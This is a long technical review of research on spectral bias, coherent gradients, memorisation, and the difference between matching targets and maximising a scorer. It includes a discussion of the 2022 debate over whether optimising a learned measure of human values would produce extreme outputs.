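In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves, with between 5 and 50 cycles over the input range. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest, a tendency they call spectral bias. According to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), learning time grows as the square of the frequency, so a wave ten times as fast takes a hundred times as long to learn.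 *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) examines how the bias can vary with the function that each hidden unit applies.

Rahaman and colleagues found the same order with handwritten digits. They trained a network to separate two classes of digit, with high-frequency noise added to the targets. The network matched the clean targets best at around step 200, and its error on them then rose as it learned the noise. They also found that random changes to a trained network's weights damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones, so updates made for other examples might erase an exception more easily than a broad pattern. Fast patterns become easier to learn when the data lie on a complicated surface within the input space, so how hard an exception is to learn also depends on how the data are arranged.

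Large classifiers also show this bias, but they don't simply learn smooth functions. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil (2021) measured the bias in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near examples of each class. This fits the premise that ordinary examples limit odd outputs on nearby inputs, but it allows for erratic behaviour further away.

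### Coherent gradients

An eigenvalue is large when the gradients of many examples add up. If v is an eigenvector of length 1, with one entry vᵢ per training input, its eigenvalue is

λ = ‖ Σᵢ vᵢ · ∇_w f(xᵢ; w) ‖²

In the two-input example, the output gradients have the same length and almost the same direction, so their sum is long and their difference is short.

In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) explains training in general by this kind of reinforcement. According to the coherent-gradients hypothesis, similar examples have similar gradients. When the gradients are averaged, components that many examples share add up, while a component that helps only one example is divided by the number of examples. The weights therefore change fastest in directions that improve many examples at once. If the examples have nothing in common, training fits each one separately.

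Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a linear model that has six weights and four training examples. Each example has one feature of its own, and all four share another. The average gradient is proportional to

(¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1)

so the shared weight moves four times as fast as each private one. By the time the model fits its training examples, the shared weight has reached 0.8 and each private weight 0.2. A new example with the shared feature then gets 80% of the correct output. If we replace each weight with a product of two weights, as in a simple two-layer network, the shared feature's advantage grows during training, because a larger weight in one layer increases the gradient of its partner in the other.

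Chatterjee trained a network with one hidden layer on five versions of the 60,000 MNIST training digits, with the labels of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the digits shuffled. Wrong labels are a good stand-in for isolated exceptions, because a digit with a wrong label usually resembles many digits with correct ones. The network learned the correct labels faster than the wrong ones, and learned more slowly overall when more labels were shuffled. But within 100,000 steps it reached 100% training accuracy on all five versions.

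Chatterjee then changed the averaging by clipping the most extreme slopes for every weight in each batch of 100 examples, so that a single example could not move a weight very far. With two or more slopes clipped at each end, training accuracy never exceeded the proportion of correct labels, about 77.5% in the dataset with 25% noise. Heavy clipping also made accuracy fall late in training, partly because the modified steps did not always go in a direction that would lower the loss.

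Chatterjee and Zielinski extended the tests to ImageNet and a much larger classifier, ResNet-50. They measured how many examples in a sample of 50,000 benefit on average from a small step on one of them, including that example. On real photographs, the average peaked at about 40 and stayed around 20 while the loss was falling. When they replaced all the pictures with random noise, the average was usually below 5, and a typical step benefited only one or two examples.

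AlexNet, the older classifier, is an awkward case because its figure for random pictures also reached 40, although the peak for real photographs was more than twice as high. Chatterjee and Zielinski traced this to differences between layers. The gradients of the random pictures were almost at right angles to one another in the first layer but overlapped a lot in later layers. A single figure for the whole network can therefore fail to show where it memorises.

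Their intervention gives clearer evidence. They computed gradients for three groups of 256 pictures and, for each weight, used the median of the three values instead of the average. A value that is large because of one picture usually appears in only one group, so the median removes it. When noise replaced half the pictures, ordinary training fitted all of them, though it learned the noise later than the real photographs, and ended with a gap of 77.13 percentage points between training and test accuracy. With the median, the network learned the real photographs but not the noise, and the gap was 25.90 points. When all the pictures were noise, the network trained with the median learned nothing.

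In another test, photographs that ResNet-50 reliably learns early had more closely aligned gradients than ones it learns late. But when Chatterjee and Zielinski trained on one photograph at a time, the number of steps needed did not differ significantly between the two groups. So the delay came from how a photograph relates to the rest of the training set, which must be true for the argument to hold.

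They doubt that training just tries simple functions before complicated ones. If it did, they argue, the late photographs would be those near the boundaries between classes, and a network trained only on them should easily classify the early ones. That network got 17% of the early ones right, compared with 71% for a network trained on other early photographs. This result counts against one intuitive picture of spectral bias, but not against the eigenvalue account, in which an example's difficulty also depends on the other examples.

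### Later tests of the hypothesis

*Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes a 2020 follow-up by Zielinski and others as the first large-scale confirmation of coherent gradients, but the follow-up came from the same group, so it isn't independent support. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that Chatterjee and Zielinski themselves wrote in 2020 that the connection between gradient alignment and generalisation "is complicated". It adds that a few difficult examples strongly influence the average gradient once the network classifies the regular ones correctly.

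Gradient size doesn't separate correctly labelled examples from those with shuffled labels very well. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) reports that, in a ResNet-18, the total gradient from the correctly labelled examples was only slightly larger. The part of the gradient that depends on the labels, however, came mainly from the correctly labelled examples.

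*Background Gradients Shape Memorization in Flow Matching* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether training on other examples works against learning an exception. Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into pictures, and the network sometimes reproduces a training picture almost exactly. The researchers fixed how often each target picture appeared in training and varied the other pictures in its class. The networks reproduced 80.7% of the targets when there were 25 other pictures repeated 16 times each, and 18.0% when there were 400 distinct ones.

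Yin and colleagues trained two copies of a generator from the same starting point, one with the targets and one without. The difference between the copies' gradients on the other pictures shows how strongly training on those pictures counteracts the weight changes that the targets cause. The researchers then swapped this response, during training, between generators trained on distinct pictures and generators trained on repeated ones. Using the response from distinct pictures in the repeated-picture generators reduced the share of generated pictures that copied a target from 2.520% to 1.601%. The reverse swap raised it from 0.439% to 1.249%. Random changes of the same size had weaker effects.

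Each swap accounted for roughly 40% of the difference in copying between the two conditions, so opposition from other examples is a cause but may not be the only one. The generators trained on distinct pictures also learned more slowly in general. After twice as many steps, they reproduced 30.0% of the targets, compared with 78.0% in the other condition. These results come from 32 by 32 pixel pictures, with ten targets at a time in the swap experiments.

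Networks don't always learn exceptions last. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, studied training with step sizes near the limit where training becomes unstable. Among 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks, they gave 50 typical ones the wrong label and moved another 50 far from the average of their class. They halved the step size in a copy of each run and compared the copy with the original at equal training time (the step size times the number of steps). The larger steps sped up learning on both unusual groups and slowed it on ordinary pictures.

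When the researchers moved the 50 outliers in random directions instead of a common one, the advantage largely disappeared. This supports the idea that aligned gradients produced the advantage, but it also means that a small group of exceptions can be learned early if their gradients line up. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, only the mislabelled pictures benefited, because their gradients stayed large after the others had shrunk. The effect weakened as the number of classes grew.

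### Late or never

The first four premises imply that the network learns exceptions late, not that it never learns them. In the two-input example the outputs eventually reach exactly 1 and 0, and Chatterjee's network fitted every wrong label. To keep an exception out for good, something must either stop training before the network learns it or permanently oppose it.

A penalty on weight changes can do this. Suppose we add 0.05 times the squared length of the total weight change to the loss in the two-input example. Each pattern then reaches only λ/(λ + 0.1) of its target, which is 95% for the shared part and 9% for the difference. The outputs settle at about 0.52 and 0.43 no matter how long we train. Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights towards zero, may have a similar effect. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe it as a background force that only strongly shared directions overcome.

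Feature learning can instead speed up an exception. If the kernel between u and o falls from 0.99 to 0.9 during training, the difference shrinks ten times as fast.

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, can train before they copy their training data. They trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small pictures of faces. The models produced good new faces after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. They began to copy training pictures after about 300 steps for every picture in the dataset, so copying started later with larger datasets. With batches of 512 pictures, that is roughly 150,000 passes over the data.

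If each example has only a 1/N share of the average, we would expect the delay before copying begins to grow with the dataset. Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay more specifically. They argue that a model must learn a very irregular function to copy its training data, and that networks learn irregular functions slowly. With a large enough dataset, copying never begins because the model lacks the capacity to represent this function, so coupling alone doesn't explain the absence of copying.

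Repetition can shorten the delay, because a hundred copies of an exception have a hundred times the weight of a single copy in the average. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier study of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, in which most of the pictures researchers extracted had at least a hundred near-duplicates in the training data.

In experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues, doubling the network's width roughly halved both the time needed to produce good pictures and the time before copying began, so the period of useful training without copying stayed proportionally the same. But a larger model can memorise a larger dataset, so it will copy some datasets late in training that a smaller model would never copy.

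A network's design matters as well as its size. Batch normalisation rescales activities inside a network using their average and spread across the current batch. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) derives how this affects a network that already fits the rest of the batch but is still memorising an outlier. Batch normalisation makes the outlier's update point less in the direction that the other examples share, so the network can learn the outlier more selectively.

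Adaptive optimisers such as Adam take relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients, which weakens the premise that changes affecting only one input happen slowly. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) analyses a simplified version that uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. In the model with four private features and one shared feature, this rule removes the shared feature's fourfold advantage. The private and shared weights all reach 0.5, and a new example gets 50% of the correct output instead of 80%.

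The rule helps an exception only if some weights affect mainly that exception. If 99 examples have a slope of +1 for a weight and the exception has a slope of −1, the average is still positive, so the step moves the weight in the wrong direction for the exception.

Ma and colleagues also trained networks on seven datasets. Networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, another adaptive method, had about the same test accuracy as those trained with plain gradient descent on random batches, but were much less robust to noise and input attacks. This suggests that adaptive methods produce less smooth functions, although the experiments didn't measure memorisation. Yin and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, and still found that distinct background pictures greatly reduced copying. Adaptive step sizes therefore don't remove the opposition from other examples, at least in small image generators.

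## The rival case: the difference lies in what is being optimised

Nearly all the experiments in the previous section trained networks to match a target, such as a label, a wave or a training picture. An attacker usually tries to make a score as high as possible. On the rival view, this difference explains why attacks find absurd outputs and ordinary training rarely produces them. Whether the input or the weights are changed matters little on this view.

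### Matching an answer and maximising a score

By the kernel formula, a small step made for input u changes the output there by −η · K(u, u) · s(u). With a squared-error loss, the slope s(u) shrinks as the output approaches the target, and the steps stop when the output reaches it. To make the output as large as possible, we use −f as the loss. Its slope is −1 whatever the output is, so there is no output value at which this loss stops the steps.

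Suppose the linear scorer with 10,000 weights gives an input a score of 0 and we want it to be 2, an ordinary score. If each step closes half the remaining gap, the score goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and reaches 1.998 after ten steps. If we instead want the highest score we can get, and each step adds 1, the score is 10 after ten steps and 100 after a hundred, although ordinary scores rarely go beyond 2 or 3. With suitable step sizes, we get the same scores whether we change the weights or the input, and only the side effects on other inputs differ.

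Real searches are less clear-cut. An attacker who can't move any pixel by more than ε eventually runs out of room. A classifier in training never quite matches its labels, because a label amounts to a probability of 100%, and the network can only approach that by raising its raw score for ever. But the rise is very slow. With two categories, a constant kernel value of 1 and a starting score of 0, the raw score f at training time t satisfies

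f + e^f = t + 1

At time 1,000,000 the score is about 13.8. A search that simply maximised it would have reached 1,000,000.

Language models often have a finite target even for the raw scores, because the same phrase can continue in different ways. If, in the training text, "mat" follows a phrase 60% of the time and "sofa" 40%, the average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the model predicts exactly those shares. Predicting "mat" with 99% confidence raises the loss to 1.85. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes ordinary training in similar terms, as approximating the function between expected inputs and outputs.

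Universal perturbations also support the rival view, because a search for errors found a change that caused them on most images, even though the same change had to be applied to every image.

Matching can also produce errors if the target is wrong. Szegedy and colleagues' attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label, and a mislabelled training photograph sets the same kind of target for the weights. So the rival view has to claim both that ordinary training aims at moderate targets and that most of those targets are correct. The first claim explains the lack of extreme outputs well. The second explains the lack of isolated exploits only to the extent that odd targets are rare, and it doesn't explain why networks usually learn the odd ones late.

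### The argument over generated faces

The two views were at issue in a 2022 argument about pictures of faces. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed what she saw as holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. One step in that argument is the claim that human values are fragile. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had suggested that an AI with all our values except a dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

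Grace objected that this example sets a whole component to zero, whereas a system trained on a lot of data is more likely to get things slightly wrong. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look human, but face generators don't leave out noses. Almost none of the faces she saw on a website of generated portraits were obviously misshapen, and she included eight of them without picking the best. The one bad case she remembered was a face made of neon green goo. She thought that a system that learned her values as well as generators had learned faces might carry them out better than she did.

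Critics replied that she should have looked at the image a network rates as most face-like, instead of the typical faces a generator draws. They argued that a powerful system acting on a learned measure of value would search for whatever scores highest. They expected the top-rated image not to look human. One critic admitted not having tested this prediction, but it is plausible, given that Nguyen and colleagues fooled classifiers with meaningless images.

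Others answered that nobody builds generators that way and that "most face-like" is ambiguous. A generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and setting all the numbers to zero, their most probable value, gives a normal face. One commenter posted the result for StyleGAN2-ADA, a well-known generator. The critics didn't think this helped, because the most probable output is not the best one. A language model's most probable essay might be one word long, and someone who wants an excellent essay needs a reliable way to recognise excellence.

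The website's faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which complicates the claim that training only matches a network's outputs to its training data. A GAN consists of two networks. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a picture is real, and training changes the generator's weights to raise D on the pictures it produces. This maximises a score over many examples, yet the faces look normal.

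They look normal because the scorer keeps changing. An ideal discriminator gives a picture x the score

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_real and p_gen are how often x occurs among real and generated pictures. If the generator draws some kind of picture nine times as often as it occurs in reality, D falls to 0.1, and the generator gains by drawing it less. When the two frequencies agree everywhere, D is 0.5 for every picture and there is nothing left to gain. The generator maximises at each step, but the moving scorer makes it match in the long run.

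One critic predicted that if developers stopped training the discriminator but kept training the generator, the generator would start to draw strange, inhuman images. This is a better test of the rival view than a search over pixels, because it changes only the scorer and keeps the network, the variable and the number of examples the same. The coupling argument gives little reason to doubt the prediction, since a trick that fools a frozen discriminator might work for every list of random numbers.

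Diffusion models, which had largely replaced GANs for drawing pictures to order, do match in training, because they learn to predict the noise that someone has added to a picture. But users often combine them with a scorer when they draw, a method called guidance. Guided drawing aims roughly at pictures in proportion to

p(x) · p(y | x)^g

where p(x) is how typical the picture is, p(y | x) is the scorer's probability that it shows the requested thing y, and g is the strength of the guidance. Suppose a normal face is 1,000 times as typical as some grotesque one, but the scorer gives the grotesque one 0.99 and the normal one 0.90. With g = 1, the normal face is still about 900 times as likely to appear. The grotesque one becomes more likely once g exceeds about 72. These numbers are invented, but one of Grace's defenders reported the same trade-off in diffusion models that plan actions, where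 stronger guidance gives plans that score higher and are less realistic.

A critic argued that this restraint only works when what we want is already typical. Ordinary faces are typical of photographs, so a model that draws them loses little by staying close to its training data. A diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces, and then guided by a face scorer, would probably draw nightmarish faces. On this argument, matching keeps outputs normal by keeping them within the range of the examples, which seriously limits a system that people want to outperform its examples.

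The critics and Grace's defenders also disagreed about how much a low error rate is worth. If one generated face in a million is grotesque, someone who looks at 1,000 faces has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. But if a flawed scorer rates grotesque faces highest, someone who generates ten million faces and keeps the top-scoring one will almost certainly end up with a grotesque one. The generator's weights are identical in both cases. A guarantee about average behaviour therefore doesn't carry over to the results of a search, even if the search only chooses from the generator's own outputs.

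One of Grace's sympathisers accepted part of this but thought it changed the problem. They argued that people judge faces almost perfectly, so developers can notice and correct mistakes, but that people are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan is good. If so, the difficulty lies less in how complicated human values are than in how well anyone can check the results. This is also relevant to training, because maximising a score gives good results only to the extent that the scoring is accurate.

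### One example or many, matching or maximising

We can't use the faces dispute to judge how much coupling matters because, like the panda example, it compares searches that differ in both the variable searched over and the objective. We can keep the variable the same by considering only searches over weights, and then vary the objective and the number of examples.

| | Match a given answer | Maximise a scorer |
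|---|---|---|
| One example | Fitting an untrained network to a single picture | Training a language model on a single problem for its best solution |
| Many examples | Ordinary training of classifiers, diffusion models and language models | Training a language model against a fixed reward model |

The coupling argument predicts a difference between the rows, because only the bottom row has other examples to counteract an odd output, whereas the rival view predicts a difference between the columns.

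Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2018), in *Deep Image Prior*, provide the standard example for the top left cell. They took a convolutional network with random weights, gave it a fixed list of random numbers as input and trained it to output one particular picture. When that picture was a photograph with added noise, the network reproduced the natural structure first and the noise only later. Stopping the training at the right moment therefore gave a cleaner photograph, although the network had not been trained on any other.

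The network's design can therefore be enough to make training favour sensible outputs, without a sum over examples. But the result doesn't rule out coupling, because a picture consists of many outputs. The loss adds up the errors on all the pixels, each with its own target, and all the pixels depend on the same weights. The kernel between two pixels of one picture then has the same role as the kernel between two inputs, and smooth patterns across the pixels can be learned faster than noise for the reasons in the previous section. The experiment also provides little evidence about extreme outputs, because the target was an ordinary photograph and the loss didn't reward going beyond it.

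### Training on one problem for one record

The top right cell is more informative, because the objective doesn't limit the score or average in other problems. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's openly available language model, on one scientific or engineering problem at a time. At each step, the model made 512 attempts at the problem, a program scored them, and one update changed a small set of added weights. After 50 steps, at a cost of about $500, the researchers kept only the highest-scoring solution.

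Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts, normally aims to raise the average score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used an objective that favours the best attempts:

J = average over starting points s of log( average over attempts a of e^(β · R(s, a)) )

Here R is the score and β controls how strongly the best attempts count. Each attempt's weight in the update is e^(β·R) divided by the average of e^(β·R), minus 1. Attempts with positive weights become more likely and those with negative weights less likely. The researchers also added a penalty for moving away from the original model.

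Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. An objective that raises the average score gives them weights of −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, the new objective gives them weights of about −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so the middle attempt also becomes less likely. With β = 5, the weights are about −1.00, −0.98 and +1.98, so the update depends almost entirely on which attempt scored highest. No single β worked well throughout, so the method adjusts β for each starting point.

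The method also starts most attempts from a solution the model has already found. The program that picks this solution favours ones that have led to a high score, with a bonus for good ones it has rarely tried. This part of the method searches over solutions and doesn't involve the weights.

The table compares the results with the best earlier ones and with the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without training or reuse.

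| Problem | Better if | Best earlier result | No training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound | lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound | lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound | higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program on an A100 chip, microseconds | lower | 4,531.5 | 9,219.7 | 2,198.2 |
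| GPU program on an H100 chip, microseconds | lower | 1,371.1 | 5,390.3 | 1,161.2 |
| Programming contest on fishing nets, points | higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest on production planning, points | higher | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data, score | higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The first three rows are open problems in mathematics in which a suitable step function proves a bound. The GPU programs carry out an operation from AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The method set records on every problem in the table except the second autocorrelation inequality. Outside the table, it matched the best known ways to pack circles into a square, and its programs for another GPU operation were no faster than the best human one.

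Some of these results are far better than anything the untrained model produced. Its best H100 program in 25,600 attempts took more than four times as long to run as the one found through training. But on the Erdős problem, the untrained model had already beaten the earlier record, and training improved the result slightly. The record solution is an asymmetric function with 600 pieces, while the best human solution had 51.

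### Why the records are not exploits

These scores are far outside the usual range, but they count as exploits only if they also miss what the designers wanted. The mathematical problems leave hardly any room for that. A function that broke the constraints scored zero, and Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed the results, explained that anyone can check the new bounds by evaluating the functions at a finite set of points. The score and the goal are the same, so maximising the score gives a better proof.

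The scorers for the other problems are less exact. A GPU program scored zero if it gave wrong answers or ran out of time, but the scorer allowed a margin of numerical error. The winning program used this margin by storing intermediate results at lower precision. The competition's organisers judged this fully consistent with the rules, but warned that it could cause numerical instability in full workloads. They also found that the program's main advantage was sound, since it combined operations that most human entries had left separate. It was also faster than the human entries on three other types of chip, although programs were timed only on the H100 during training.

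The single-cell task comes closest to an exploit. It measures how well an algorithm recovers data that the benchmark's designers have held back, and the winning algorithm included steps that directly optimised this measure. Eric Sun, the biologist who reviewed it, cautioned that better scores on such measures may not lead to new biological insights. However, training used pancreas data, and the improvement also held on blood and lung data not used in training, so the algorithm wasn't merely fitted to one dataset.

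None of the three expert reviews describes a record solution as cheating. That is reassuring about these solutions but not about maximisation in general, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose problems whose scorers are hard to exploit. If the scorer added a point for every exclamation mark, the same objective would favour the attempt with the most exclamation marks.

### What produced the extreme scores

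The researchers also removed parts of the method, one or more at a time, and reran it on the H100 problem. They timed the resulting programs on their own system, which gives slightly different figures from the official leaderboard.

| Training objective | Reuse of earlier solutions | Fastest program, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the best, adjusted β | yes | 1,203.10 |
| Favours the best, constant β | yes | 1,483.83 |
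| Average score | yes | 1,985.67 |
| No training | yes | 2,060.70 |
| Favours the best, adjusted β | no | 5,274.03 |
| Average score | no | 5,328.73 |
| No training | no | 5,352.36 |

With the usual objective and no reuse, training on this single problem produced a best program less than 1% faster than the best one produced without training. The gain should have been much larger if other problems in the average were the main thing keeping training away from extreme scores.

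With reuse in place, training on the average score saved 75 microseconds compared with no training, while training with the objective that favours the best attempts saved 858. Both training runs changed the same weights for the same problem, so neither the variable being changed nor the number of problems can explain the gap. This is good evidence for the rival view, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues give a single result for each setting and accept that more tuning might improve the weaker ones.

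Reuse made the largest difference, and it doesn't change the weights. The record therefore came from searching over both solutions and weights, not from weight training alone.

No experiment has tested the coupling argument directly. One could test it by training the same model in separate runs on one, ten and a hundred problems, keeping the objective, scorer, reuse and number of attempts per problem the same. If the best scores became less extreme as the number of problems grew, the sum over examples would matter. The scores might stay just as extreme, though, because a trick that speeds up one GPU program often speeds up others. It would also help to measure the model's answers to unrelated problems, because the objective ignores them and training could make them worse without lowering the score.

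### When one output has no limit and its neighbour has a target

We can at least calculate what other examples do to a maximising search in a simple case. Take the two inputs from the previous section, u and o, with a kernel value of 0.99 between them and both outputs starting at 0. A faulty scorer rewards the output on u without limit, while the output on o should stay at 0. Adding the two losses, −f(u) and ½f(o)², gives

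df(u)/dt = 1 − 0.99 · f(o)

df(o)/dt = 0.99 − f(o)

The output on o soon settles at 0.99. From then on, the output on u grows at a rate of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, about a fiftieth of the rate without o. The table shows the outputs at time 100 for this and other objectives.

| Objective | Output on u | Output on o |
|---|---|---|
| Match u to 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Match u to 1 and o to 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
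| Maximise u | 100 | 99 |
| Maximise u and match o to 0 | 2.97 | 0.99 |
| Maximise both | 199 | 199 |

Both explanations apply here. If u has a target, the output on u can't become extreme, whether or not the objective includes o. If u has no target, the ordinary example greatly slows the growth of the output on u but never stops it, and that output reaches about 21 by time 1,000. When the scorer rewards both outputs, coupling speeds up the search.

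With 99 ordinary examples, coupled as in the previous section, the output on u still grows at a rate of about 0.0101, roughly half as fast as with one. Each ordinary output settles only 0.01 away from its target. At time 10,000 the output on u is about 101, so the exploit is extreme and nearly perfectly isolated. Reaching that point takes about half a million steps, because larger steps would make the ordinary outputs unstable.

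This calculation assumes a fixed kernel, no penalty on large weight changes and no early stopping. Under those conditions, an unlimited objective eventually produces the result that the coupling argument says training should avoid. How long this takes depends on the size of the part of u's gradient that the ordinary inputs' gradients can't reproduce. With a kernel value of 0.99 that part is very small, but the value is invented, and the part may be much larger in real networks.

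## How far an update reaches in real networks

The coupling argument assumes that an input that might carry an isolated exploit has a large kernel with many ordinary training inputs. We can't tell from the kernel formula alone whether this is true of real networks. Researchers have measured how an update on one input changes outputs on others in image classifiers, simulators of fluid flow and language models. In most results, the update changes outputs much more on similar inputs than on dissimilar ones, but inputs that a network treats as similar may not look similar to a person.

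### How stiffness fades with distance

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, studied whether a small step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on another. If it does, they call the two examples stiff, and if it raises the loss, anti-stiff. They measured this from the two loss gradients, g(u) and g(o), without taking the step:

sign stiffness = average of the sign of g(u) · g(o)

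cosine stiffness = average of the cosine between g(u) and g(o)

A sign stiffness of 1 means that every step on one example lowers the loss on the other, and 0 means that steps raise that loss as often as they lower it.

Fort and colleagues trained several kinds of network on four sets of small images. At various stages of training, they froze the weights and compared the gradients of about 500 images, or 3,000 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Before training, a step on one image tended to reduce the error only on other images in its category. As training went on, it began to reduce the error on images in other categories too. Once a network started to overfit, both effects faded towards zero, even between training images of the same category.

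CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 categories into groups of five related ones. Fort and colleagues trained a network on the categories without using the groups. Stiffness was highest within a category, but it was also higher than usual between categories in the same group. There was also a rougher division between living and non-living things.

When BERT, an early language model from Google, was fine-tuned to judge how one sentence relates to another, stiffness within a class started high and fell towards zero, as with the pictures. Unlike with the pictures, stiffness between classes started negative, meaning that a step that taught the model one answer made it worse on examples with a different answer. This is the gradient interference that the coupling argument relies on, and it was strongest early in training.

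To relate stiffness to distance, Fort and colleagues scaled all the pictures to the same length and defined the distance between two as 1 minus their cosine. Identical pictures are 0 apart, pictures at right angles are 1 apart and opposite ones are 2 apart. Among pictures of the same category, stiffness fell with distance. They fitted a straight line to this decline and called the distance where the line reached zero the dynamical critical length. The critical length shrank during training and was shorter in networks trained with larger steps, even among networks with the same training loss.

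If stiffness fades with distance, training on ordinary examples can counteract an exploit only if those examples are close to it. If the critical length also shrinks during training, this effect is weaker late in training, when networks usually learn exceptions.

But low stiffness doesn't always mean weak coupling. In the earlier example, two inputs have a kernel of 0.99 between them and targets of 1 and 0. After training has fitted their average, both outputs are near 0.5, so one is too low and the other too high. The cosine between their loss gradients is then −0.99, although the kernel has not changed. In a large dataset, the cosines could average to zero because pairs like this one cancel out pairs whose errors are in the same direction.

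This explanation is less convincing for two pictures of the same category, because the usual classification loss always pushes up the score for the correct category. So the fading that Fort and colleagues found within categories probably reflects a real change in the output gradients.

### Local elasticity

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, avoided this ambiguity by measuring outputs instead of losses. After a step on u, they computed

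relative change = |change in f(o)| / |change in f(u)|

For a small step, this is the size of K(o, u) / K(u, u), the relative side effect from the kernel formula. He and Su call a network locally elastic if this ratio is large when o and u are similar and declines gradually as they become less similar.

One experiment compared ReLU networks with linear networks of the same size on two artificial datasets whose points lie on curved or folded surfaces. The correlation between the relative change and the distance along the surface was −0.97 and −0.92 for the ReLU networks, and −0.48 and −0.14 for the linear networks. An update to a linear network can greatly change its output on a distant point.

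He and Su derive an approximate formula for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, random weights and fixed output weights:

relative change ≈ |o · u + 1| / (‖u‖² + 1) × share of the hidden units active on u that are also active on o

A linear network has only the first factor. Suppose u and o each have squared length 99 and their inner product is 49. The first factor is then 50/100, or 0.5. With random weights, about two thirds of the units active on u are also active on o, so the ReLU lowers the relative change to about 0.33, which makes the update only a little more local in this case.

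Training can make a network more locally elastic, meaning that a step on one input changes the outputs on similar inputs more than on dissimilar ones. He and Su trained networks to separate one broad class, such as mammals, from another, such as vehicles, and recorded how much a step on each mammal changed the outputs on the others. They used these changes to sort the mammals into two groups, which largely matched cats and dogs, although the networks had no labels for either. The sorting worked better with trained weights than with random ones, so training must have strengthened this effect.

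He and Su conclude that a network can fit the label of one input without greatly changing its outputs on most of the inputs it already fits, much like a method that copies the label of the nearest known example. This is a problem for the coupling argument, which doesn't apply to inputs with few training examples in the affected neighbourhood.

The neighbourhood doesn't always shrink during training. In *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tracked the relative change in networks that predict a number instead of a category. It was small at first, rose quickly and then stayed large, so late updates had a wider relative effect than early ones. For classifiers, they measured the change in the whole list of probabilities instead of in one output. By this measure, an update affected its own class more than other classes, and the effect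 within the class stayed fairly steady during training.

These results can be consistent with the falling stiffness that Fort and colleagues found, because relative change measures only how much an output moves, while stiffness also measures whether the move helps or harms. If an update shifts the outputs on neighbouring inputs as much as before, but improves half of them and harms the other half, stiffness falls to zero and relative change stays the same. The difference matters to the coupling argument because training would work against an odd answer that harms the outputs on neighbouring inputs.

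*Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* found the narrowest reach, in networks that simulate fluids. These networks predict a fluid's next state from its current one, then use that prediction to predict the state after it. The training data included 6,500 simulated flows for each of three kinds of starting condition, all governed by the same equations. An update for one kind of flow had almost no influence on predictions for the others. Within one kind, its influence faded quickly as the simulated time between two states grew. Because the equations don't change with time, a person who knew the physics would expect a correction at one moment to apply at every other.

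But this study measured a step that lowers the loss on one state while changing the network's outputs as little as possible, rather than an ordinary gradient step. The comparisons used batches of 48 states with 65,536 outputs each, or about 3.1 million outputs in total, and the two networks had about 5 million and 13 million weights. With more weights than outputs, such a step may be able to correct the outputs for one state and barely change those for the others, even if an ordinary step would change them all.

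### One new text in a language model

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues measured the side effects of teaching a language model a single text. They used another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The texts range from plain facts to words in random order. One makes odd claims about hurricanes and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion.

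Sun and colleagues ran a separate experiment for every text. While a model was undergoing ordinary training on instructions or on Wikipedia, they replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with the new text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then gave the model the beginnings of other sentences on the same theme, such as one about the colour of sand, and calculated a priming score:

priming = average over test prompts of [ P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword) ]

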